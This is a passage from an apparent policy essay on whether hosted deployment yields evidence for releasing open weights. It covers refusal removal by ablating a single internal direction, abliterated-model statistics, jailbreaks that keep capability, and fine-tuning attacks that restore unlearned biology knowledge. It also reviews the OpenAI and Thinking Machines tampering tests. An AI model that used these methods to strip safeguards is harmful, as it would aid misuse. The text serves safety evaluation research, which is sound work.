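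The backlog then grew. In November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded just 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that this record covers only open-source projects, so it omits the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own software. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a more favourable count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, which still left almost 88% of the vulnerabilities without a confirmed patch.

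Outsiders can't easily judge how much safer all this has made anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also complains, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the company withholds the details needed to check its account. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Whoever is right about the model, a developer that wants credit for giving defenders time should point to the repairs defenders made, because the number of months is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

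Because repairs reduce the danger itself, publishing the weights in June could be safer than publishing them in January even if the developer learned nothing new about its model during the closed period. But the remaining risk may still be too high. If repairs lowered the chance of a disaster from a hypothetical 30% to 20%, most people would still want the developer to wait.

A project like Glasswing does produce evidence about the model, much of it evidence of danger. Finding a flaw is a large part of exploiting it, so the defenders' work also showed what an attacker could do with the same model. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated as serious and found that 1,587 were real. One partner, a bank, also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a use well outside the project's original purpose.

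The two benefits also call for different users. Defenders gain the most from a head start if attackers don't have the model yet, which favours a small, carefully chosen group. Unexpected faults and new kinds of misuse are more likely to appear when the whole public has access. Thinking Machines would admit defenders first and the public later. A developer with only a few weeks between the hosted launch and the release may have to choose between the two benefits.

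## What refusals on a hosted service say about the released model

A high refusal rate on a hosted service is little reassurance about releasing the model's weights. Providers can easily measure how often the hosted model refuses harmful requests, but this measurement carries over to the published weights less well than any other. People who run the downloaded file unchanged will get much the same refusals as hosted users did, while people who want harmful answers will look for a copy that someone has modified to provide them.

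Developers train a model to refuse requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and this later training mostly leaves the knowledge in place. The risk of releasing the weights therefore depends more on what the model is able to do than on how often it refuses requests.

### How narrow the habit is

A chat model's refusals can depend on a small part of its internal activity, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found in each one a single pattern of internal activity on which refusal depended. Suppressing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused before, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one of Google's Gemma models declined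 to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

For a release, the abilities a model keeps without its refusals matter more than the refusals themselves. With its refusals removed, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% before, and its score in school mathematics fell from 91.2% to 90.8%. Scores dropped consistently only on a test of truthfulness, which includes subjects that models tend to refuse. Removing the refusals from a model of this size cost less than $5 in computing. In the older Llama 2 models, much of the resistance that remained came from the system prompt, which people who run the model themselves can leave out.

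Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also doubted that their work much changed the risks of open models, since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

Refusal training was also narrow in which parts of a model's output it changed. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety-trained models differed from versions without this training mainly in the first few words of their output. A small Llama 2 model began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version without safety training begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Much of the safety-trained model's apparent avoidance of harm therefore came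 from its opening words, which made it likely to continue with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues warned that a model with shallow refusals can appear safe in tests before deployment. Months of refusals on a hosted service could give the same false impression. Thinking Machines points out that people understand this shallowness only because researchers could study open weights.

### Whether newer models keep their refusals

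Later research is more complicated but not much more reassuring. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined 11 groups of requests that models decline for different reasons, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. The models' internal patterns differed between the groups, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. Suppressing the safety pattern removed most refusals of harmful requests, though the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. However, the study covered only three models, all fairly small and from 2024 or earlier.

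Developers can also train a model to keep suppressing harmful wording after the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed such wording about three times as strongly as standard training did, and kept doing so well past the opening words. This should make a hosted model harder to jailbreak with prompts, but it wouldn't necessarily make the refusals harder to remove for someone with the weights.

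*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tests the removal of refusals directly, comparing five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release. "Abliteration" is the common name for editing refusals out of a model's weights without further training. Young tried several methods on every model with the same limited budget, then had another model judge how many of 972 harmful requests each one still refused. The table gives the lowest refusal rate that any of the main methods achieved.

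| Older model → newer model | Refusals as released | Refusals left after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 3.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 3.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 4.7% → 18.0% |

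The refusal rates in the middle column do not predict those in the last. The two Gemma models refused almost equally often as released, but after removal the older one still refused more than a quarter of the requests and the newer one almost none. The newer Mistral model's refusal rate as released was 18 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, but both fell to about 4% after removal. A company hosting the newer Mistral model could have truthfully reported a large improvement in refusals, but a determined user with the weights could have removed nearly all of it.

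Small differences in the table mean little, because when Young repeated the process on the two smallest models, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 points. The remaining refusals may also be due more to the limited budget than to the models. Other people had published altered copies of some of the same models. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the requests, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%. Both copies' average scores on capability tests stayed within one point of the originals'. A developer that tried to remove its own model's refusals and stopped after partial success could therefore badly overestimate how well the refusals would last.

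Most people who want such a model can download one. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. There are also other ways to remove safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) covers nine kinds of tampering. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

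### A benchmark of help for terrorists

Some of the requests that providers most want their models to refuse come from people planning attacks. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the first results of the non-profit's benchmark for measuring how much help models give such people. The organisation put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, asking each question once and not pressing a model that refused. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed, and their developers were in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the open-weight models had been modified to remove their refusals.

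The graders recorded whether each model complied and whether its answer gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. To judge the help, the organisation compared the model's answer with the results of its own equivalent searches.

Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave usable help. The two versions without refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

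In another 15% of responses, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. A provider that identified refusals by their opening words would count these too and get a refusal rate of 72%. This is a practical consequence of what Qi and colleagues found, since a model can still apologise without withholding anything.

Refusals also depended on the stated purpose and the subject. With the same technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the prompt gave its purpose as research instead of harm. Refusal rates ranged from around 80% for explosives to about a third for some other weapons. So even before anyone modifies the weights, a refusal rate measured during hosted deployment partly reflects who used the service and what they said they wanted.

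Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two altered models ranked near the bottom, along with two from Mistral. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. That is a fair reading of how models behave as their developers supply them, but it is less useful for deciding whether to publish weights. Falcon3 ranked high partly because it refused requests, and its rank does not indicate how it would answer after someone had removed the refusals.

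The results for the altered models also need some caution, because they cover only two models, and a model that agrees to everything may still give bad instructions. Tech Against Terrorism similarly says that the severity of a model's help matters more than how often it declines. In Young's main comparison, a classifier rated about 75% of the altered models' non-refusing answers as harmful, so about a quarter of the apparent compliance may have been of little use to an attacker. The benchmark was only in English and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. The results are good evidence that refusals can disappear almost completely, but they don't establish how dangerous a strong model would be without them.

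### What jailbreaks reveal

A good argument for still trusting hosted evidence is that users get past refusals on hosted services too, so the provider already sees some of what its model does when it doesn't refuse. If people jailbreak the model for months and obtain nothing dangerous, perhaps it can't produce anything dangerous.

This reply has become stronger as models have improved. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that some cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. More capable models lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average losses of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6, with larger losses on tasks that need more reasoning. A successful jailbreak of a strong hosted model can therefore come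 close to showing the model's full capabilities.

Even so, jailbreaks give only a lower bound on what people could do with the weights. A simple formula shows why:

share of harmful attempts that succeed = *s* × (1 − *t*) × *a*

Here *a* is how often the model would succeed at the harmful task if it never refused, *t* is the fraction of that ability lost to the jailbreak, and *s* is the share of attempts that get past the refusals and the filters. Since neither *s* nor 1 − *t* can be greater than 1, the result can't be greater than *a*. Someone who removes the refusals with little loss of ability can get close to *a*, and fine-tuning may raise the success rate above it.

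The bound gets weaker as the provider's filters get stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without refusals a dangerous model would succeed at 80% of harmful tasks and a less capable one at 40%, and that using a jailbreak lowers those rates by a tenth, to 72% and 36%. If half of all attempts get past the refusals, 1,000 attempts produce 360 successes with the dangerous model and 180 with the other, a difference that is easy to notice. If the provider adds a filter and only 2% of attempts get through, the same 1,000 attempts produce about 14 successes and 7. The dangerous model still succeeds twice as often, but the provider now has to detect a difference of about seven cases.

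Exchanges that get past a filter may go unnoticed, because the filter failed to recognise them. These are the most informative cases, and they are among the hardest to find in the logs. They may also be rare, since Zhu and colleagues found that Anthropic's own filter stopped most of the jailbreaks they tested.

If a filter blocks a request before the model processes it, there is no answer to study. But if the filter checks the model's answer, the provider can still read what the model wrote, even though the user never sees it. A developer that plans to publish weights would learn more from a hosted period by keeping and examining these blocked answers than by counting the blocks.

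It could also try to jailbreak the model with the filters off, or test a helpful-only variant. Such a variant needs no jailbreak because it is trained to comply with requests that the model would normally refuse. OpenAI tested one for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines did so for Inkling. Either method gets closer to *a* than waiting for the public to jailbreak the hosted service.

The lower bound doesn't apply to every altered copy. One of the edits Young tried lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores on capability tests by an average of 21 points, and a person who downloaded that version could do less with it than a hosted user could with the original. But the same person can go back to the original weights or find a better copy, so the risk of release depends on the best version that people can obtain.

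### Which measurements survive without the refusals

A hosted model's refusal rate, its good record against jailbreaks, and any ranking of models based on either describe what most companies will get if they build products on the unmodified weights, which is a good reason to measure them. None of these results holds once someone modifies the weights to remove the refusals.

Measurements of ordinary ability on a hosted service apply to altered copies much better than measurements of refusals do. Across the 42 altered models in Young's main comparisons, average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. If hosted users find that a model writes excellent software or makes elementary mistakes in chemistry, the developer can expect the same of most copies whose refusals have been removed, at least until someone trains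 them further.

Some tests of dangerous knowledge on the hosted model also apply to the released one, even when the model refuses to discuss the subject in conversation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when a test of hazardous knowledge requires them to answer with a single letter, so a multiple-choice test can detect knowledge that a refusal rate would hide. But choosing the right answer from a list is easier than guiding someone through a procedure. Such a test can also miss knowledge that a developer has suppressed by means other than refusal, as it did with the Llama 3 model whose knowledge Che and colleagues recovered by tampering.

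Measurements of a model's judgement are less dependable. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and abliterated models from two families on decisions that gave them no reason to refuse, and the originals refused none of 10,800. The abliterated versions still made more optimistic decisions and used fewer hedging words. Their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, so a developer couldn't apply a standard correction. A provider that found its hosted model suitably cautious would have to check the abliterated version separately.

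Agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, are harder still to judge from hosted behaviour. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) gave models 30 small security tasks in a closed environment. The official Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7% of attempts and a less restricted version in 14.0%, although neither visibly refused anything. Someone reading the official model's logs could easily have mistaken its low score for the limit of its ability.

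That gap also appeared in ordinary programming tasks, so safety training may not explain it. The official version of a smaller Qwen model scored 5.3% and the altered version 2.0%, and an altered Llama model couldn't use the tools properly. For agents, a developer therefore can't assume that a hosted model's performance reflects its full ability just because it never refuses, or that removing its restrictions will make it more capable.

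## Fine-tuning and the most a modified model can do

Someone who holds a model's weights may want it to do something dangerous that it can't do even after its refusals are removed. The model may have learned the ability during training and lost the use of it in later safety work, in which case an attacker would try to recover it. If the model never learned the ability, the attacker would have to add it.

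Prompts are a poor way to find out how far either attempt could go. If safety training has left the model's internal activity disrupted whenever dangerous biology comes up, a prompt that gets around the disruption may exist but be very hard to find. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe. Fine-tuning avoids this search by adjusting the weights directly.

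A hosted user can still add information by pasting a scientific paper into the conversation. But a prompt can't replace training, in which a model may attempt a task thousands of times while the training software reinforces whatever worked. So a provider could watch its users for a year without learning how good its model would become at hacking if someone trained it that way.

### How quickly removed knowledge came back

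Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of the small Llama 3 model from which they recovered dangerous biology knowledge. They saved eight versions during training with each of the eight unlearning methods and added one that another team had published. Their fine-tuning attacks were small, using at most 128 examples and 16 adjustments of the weights.

That was enough to raise the score on the biology test by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model generally useful. For six of the eight methods, a single adjustment raised it by more than 25 points. TAR, which was designed to withstand tampering, resisted better. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks on it raised the score by more than 10 points, but TAR was also the method that had left the model with trouble writing.

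A model can hardly learn a field of biology from 128 examples, so the quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights and the unlearning methods had only made it harder to reach.

Che and colleagues also tested whether success with one kind of attack predicts success with another. For each model, they compared the better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a prompt attack that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team on 60 of the 65. So a developer that fine-tunes its model to behave harmfully also gets an estimate of what jailbreakers will achieve, including those with methods it has never seen, and that estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

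The inference is much weaker in the other direction. The correlation between tampering and prompt attacks included relatively mild tampering, such as deleting some weights or training on harmless text. In the statistical analysis, the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks were distinct from all the others. A malicious downloader would be likely to try these two attacks, so developers most need to know about them, but a good record against jailbreaks is least informative about them.

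These results come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The researchers ran a similar experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that tampering worked against every kind of safety training they tested. Nine models were too few to establish whether tampering worked better on models where prompting also worked better.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

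If people can recover suppressed knowledge so easily, a developer may do better to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without most of the biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. Their strong filter dropped documents that contained two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A weaker version used the same filter for most of the training, but in the final phase it passed suspicious documents to a small language model and kept those the model classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

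The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology when the questions didn't list possible answers. Their performance on unrelated subjects was no worse. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The scores rose somewhat but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards included circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which had done best in the earlier comparison of unlearning methods. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but the same training didn't give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

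This is an advantage for a developer that plans to publish weights, but O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle. An attacker who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder to get. The biology material in these experiments came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and it was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information. Nobody knows how much data an attacker would need, or how much the difficulty of collecting it would hinder a serious attacker.

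Filtering protected much less when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, chosen to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract, but fine-tuning them as well removed this protection. No combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

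In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, who led the work, found it fairly persuasive to reply that a person who already has the right paper doesn't need a model to read it. O'Brien has since changed position. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) worries that *Deep Ignorance* made filtering look too good, and calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight safety. The earlier view assumed chatbots, but AI agents now greatly speed up O'Brien's research, even though O'Brien already knows how to program. An attacker who has the papers could get similar help. However, Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so a model ignorant of biology might also make poor use of a search tool. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

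OpenAI's experience with filtering gpt-oss's training data was less encouraging. It cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but hadn't had the same cuts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as one would expect without filtering. Casper and colleagues suggest that how a developer filters may matter a great deal. They also report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests.

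A developer that filters its training data to remove an ability, as Moonshot has done for a Kimi model, still has to find out how easily someone could restore that ability.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The direct way to find out is an adversarial fine-tuning test. The developer fine-tunes its own model as an attacker might after release, then measures how dangerous the result is. The test requires the weights, suitable training data and enough computing power, but no public users.

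Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could considerably improve an existing model but couldn't build one from scratch. They used OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

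The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model's performance on difficult science questions stayed about the same. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using different tasks for each.

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on a mixture of public and internal datasets. One dataset contained laboratory procedures, and the model had to find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted in them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles of the kind used in security competitions, where the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

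The biology tests compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The hacking tests compared it only with the ordinary version of o3, which almost never refused hacking tasks.

The clearest change came on a set of long written questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat. The ordinary gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the researchers' rough estimate of 20% for human experts. Someone who had only watched people use the ordinary model would have seen the refusals and could not have predicted the later score.

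The model remained limited on other biology tests. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite the extra training. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, but did worse than o3 on the rest of OpenAI's biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 on these and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

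The hacking training achieved very little. The score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, every model failed in all five simulated computer networks the researchers built, where an attacker has to carry out a long series of steps. Other methods, such as training on successful solutions or having the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four points.

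The two results have different explanations. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from using the browser. In hacking, gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, and it rarely found anything useful online. It failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. Training on a few more security puzzles did little to correct these general weaknesses.

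OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The modified gpt-oss was generally less capable than o3 and only slightly ahead of existing open models, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of biological risk. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, and that OpenAI also considered possible attackers and available safeguards.

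OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but didn't do the same to rival open models, so it probably underestimated the worst that people could do with those models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release its weights.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines followed OpenAI's example in July 2026, publishing the weights of Inkling on July 15 and Inkling-Small on July 30. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

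Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its own tests of weapons knowledge and hacking on them. It reports that these versions offered no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to open models already available to download. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

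This evidence is relevant, but outsiders can make little use of it because neither the card for Inkling nor Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the modified versions' scores or the amount of training behind them. Both cards give the ordinary models' scores (98.6% and 98.4%) on StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but those are the scores that fine-tuning would change most easily.

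It is reasonable for Thinking Machines to keep its training recipe private, since publishing it could help attackers. OpenAI also described its method only in general terms and did not release the modified weights. But it published enough results for readers to judge how large the changes were, and Thinking Machines could do the same.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling and Inkling-Small |
| --- | --- | --- |
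| Training to remove refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Training to add dangerous skills | Yes, in biology and hacking | None described |
| Attacker's assumed budget | At least $1 million of computing | Not stated |
| Comparison | OpenAI's o3 and three open models | Existing open models |
| Scores of the modified versions | Published | Not published |
| Conclusion | Small added risk in biology, weak at hacking | No material added risk |

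The second row matters most. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, which tests the abilities they already had. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be skilled in dangerous subjects. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it lacked an ability that a well-equipped attacker could teach it. This is a particular concern for Inkling because Thinking Machines is concentrating on models that customers can adapt, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company considered whether being able to customise Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, but it doesn't say how it tested this.

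Testing the smaller model separately was sensible, since a developer can't assume that a smaller version is safe because the larger one passed. Inkling-Small has less than a third as many weights as Inkling but scores higher on several programming tests, including 80.2% against 77.6% on a widely used set of software repairs. A compressed copy can run on a single top-end processor, so many more people can afford to experiment with it.

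### What one team can miss

Strictly speaking, tampering tests give a higher lower bound on what people could get from the weights, although Tse and colleagues describe them as giving tighter upper bounds. A modified model's score is the best that one team achieved, and another team may do better. Once the weights are public, many teams can try, and the worst case depends on the most successful of them.

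A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If each of *n* teams has an independent chance *p* of making the model dangerous, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 50 teams had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), any one team would probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be 92%. This calculation exaggerates the danger because it treats the teams as independent. Real teams copy each other's methods, and all of them will fail if the model is too weak. Few will have the resources OpenAI gave its own testers. Still, one failed attempt is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only one later attempt has to succeed.

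Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, that the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, that their tools were basic, and that they didn't retrain the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts would be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker working on a live system.

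Methods also improve after a release. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but people can now connect them to better tools and train them on better data, some of it generated by stronger models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used material generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. An attacker could use a newer model's output to improve an older one in the same way. Casper and colleagues add that a little fine-tuning combined with longer reasoning has raised some models well above their advertised abilities.

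By the time someone finds a way to make an old model much more capable, a newer open model may do as well without the effort. Improvements made after release are therefore most concerning for a model that is more capable than any other people can download.

A developer can allow for what its testers missed by publishing the weights only if the modified model falls well short of the dangerous level. Che and colleagues compare this margin of safety to that of buildings, which engineers design to carry several times the expected load. OpenAI had a wide margin in hacking, where gpt-oss couldn't get through even the easiest simulated networks without hints. The margin in biology was narrower. The modified model performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" risk in that field.

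### How few developers report these tests

Specialists largely agree that these tests belong in a release decision. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says tests of inputs and outputs don't let auditors assess the risks of modified models, and recommends full access to the weights. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with Z.ai, call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They say such a test should estimate what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model, because measuring the model as released isn't enough.

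Developers have been slow to follow. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. They repeated this in a version of their paper dated August, although Thinking Machines had described its tests of the Inkling models by then. Other developers may have published tests since, and some may have run them without reporting them. Che and colleagues found no report that Meta had tried tampering with its earlier models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, before releasing them. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks after gpt-oss came out and presented no comparable evaluations.

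Özcan and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's own test because it relied on an internal framework, had no external oversight and compared the model with rivals that keep improving. The complaint about oversight is a little too strong, since SecureBio took part in the testing. But OpenAI chose the standard and decided whether the model had met it, and an outside body could have done both. Wallace and colleagues share the worry about comparing models with rivals, and warn that a series of small steps could eventually lead to a very dangerous open model.

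The lack of a standard procedure is part of the difficulty. The result of a fine-tuning attack can depend heavily on the training data and settings, so a developer could fail to make its model dangerous because it chose them badly. *TamperBench* should help, because it collects attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures both how harmful a modified model is and how much general ability it keeps. The second measurement guards against mistaking a broken model for a safe one. Even so, Casper and colleagues found that no framework yet covered the full range of tampering.

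Cost is another obstacle, since a small developer may be unable to imitate an attacker with a million dollars to spend. Tse and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise by matching the testing effort to the model's ability. They reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and suggest simpler evaluations for open models well below that level.

### When to run the test

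A developer can run an adversarial fine-tuning test before anyone outside the company has used the model. Thinking Machines finished testing Inkling before it released the weights and opened hosted fine-tuning for the model, both on the same day. OpenAI did delay gpt-oss in July 2025, as Özcan and colleagues recount, but the delay mattered because staff used it to run additional safety tests.

If a developer hosts its model for six months and spends two weeks of that time fine-tuning it to test how much harm it could do, those two weeks may provide most of the evidence that supports publishing the weights. Another developer that hosted its model but skipped the fine-tuning would have very little evidence to support publishing.

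Hosted use can improve the tests by showing which misuses to test. If users find an unexpected way to commit fraud with the model, the developer can train a copy to commit that fraud as well as possible and see how much worse the problem gets. Somebody still has to do that training, because hosted use alone doesn't show what a fine-tuned copy can do.

The first test is worth running before the hosted launch because thieves could steal the weights while the model is supposed to be closed. Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests for models that may leak as well as for those that developers intend to publish. The results would also help the provider estimate early how much harm a successful jailbreak could do on its own service.

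One test may not be enough if the developer later retrains the model in response to what hosted users do, because the published weights will differ from the ones it tested. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. For a model that is hosted for a long time before release, that means testing the final version by fine-tuning it for harm shortly before the developer publishes its weights.

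## Hosted fine-tuning as a stage between the two

A closed period would provide better evidence about fine-tuning if users could fine-tune the model while its weights stayed on the provider's servers. In July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed this kind of hosted fine-tuning as a stage between API access and the release of weights. It is in a good position to try this because it already runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker.

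### The stages and their purposes

Thinking Machines describes several forms of access, each with its own users and purpose.

| Access | Who gets it | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending requests to the model | Selected defenders | Finding weaknesses, repairing systems and anticipating misuse |
| Sending requests under monitoring | The public | Observing misuse that could continue after release, and helping others prepare |
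| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how the model fails and how capable it could become in dangerous fields |
| The weights, if the evidence supports it | Everyone | Letting people run, inspect and adapt the model themselves |

The company doesn't have to release the weights at the end of the stages. At each step it would choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, and it might later release a model it had held back if defences improved. It also wants the stages to move quickly, because AI advances so fast that what defenders learn may soon be out of date.

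Much of the plan is meant to help other people prepare. Vetted defenders would use hosted fine-tuning to train models for tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws, as the winning team in a US government security competition did. Their work would make a release safer but provide little direct evidence of what attackers could do with the weights.

In practice, Thinking Machines has offered hosted fine-tuning much more widely. In its *Tinker* announcement of December 2025, the company ended the waiting list and opened the service to everyone. The first Inkling had no closed stage, but Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion weights, did. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could fine-tune the model from November 5, and the company intended to publish the weights the following week.

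The decision to release this model was more important than the word "Small" in its name suggests. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) scored it 31 on a general index of ability, 18 points above the first Inkling-Small. That would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. The week-long closed stage gives customers who already have suitable data time to train a version and try it, but anyone who must first collect the data would probably miss it. The announcement also made the release depend on outside safety tests and did not mention results from customers' fine-tuning.

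The company's July plan left open what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what changes in capability or access should halt the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. The company promised a fuller framework that would include conditions for stopping. Until a developer states such conditions, outsiders can't tell whether anything its customers did with hosted fine-tuning would have led it to keep the weights private.

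### What Tinker lets users change

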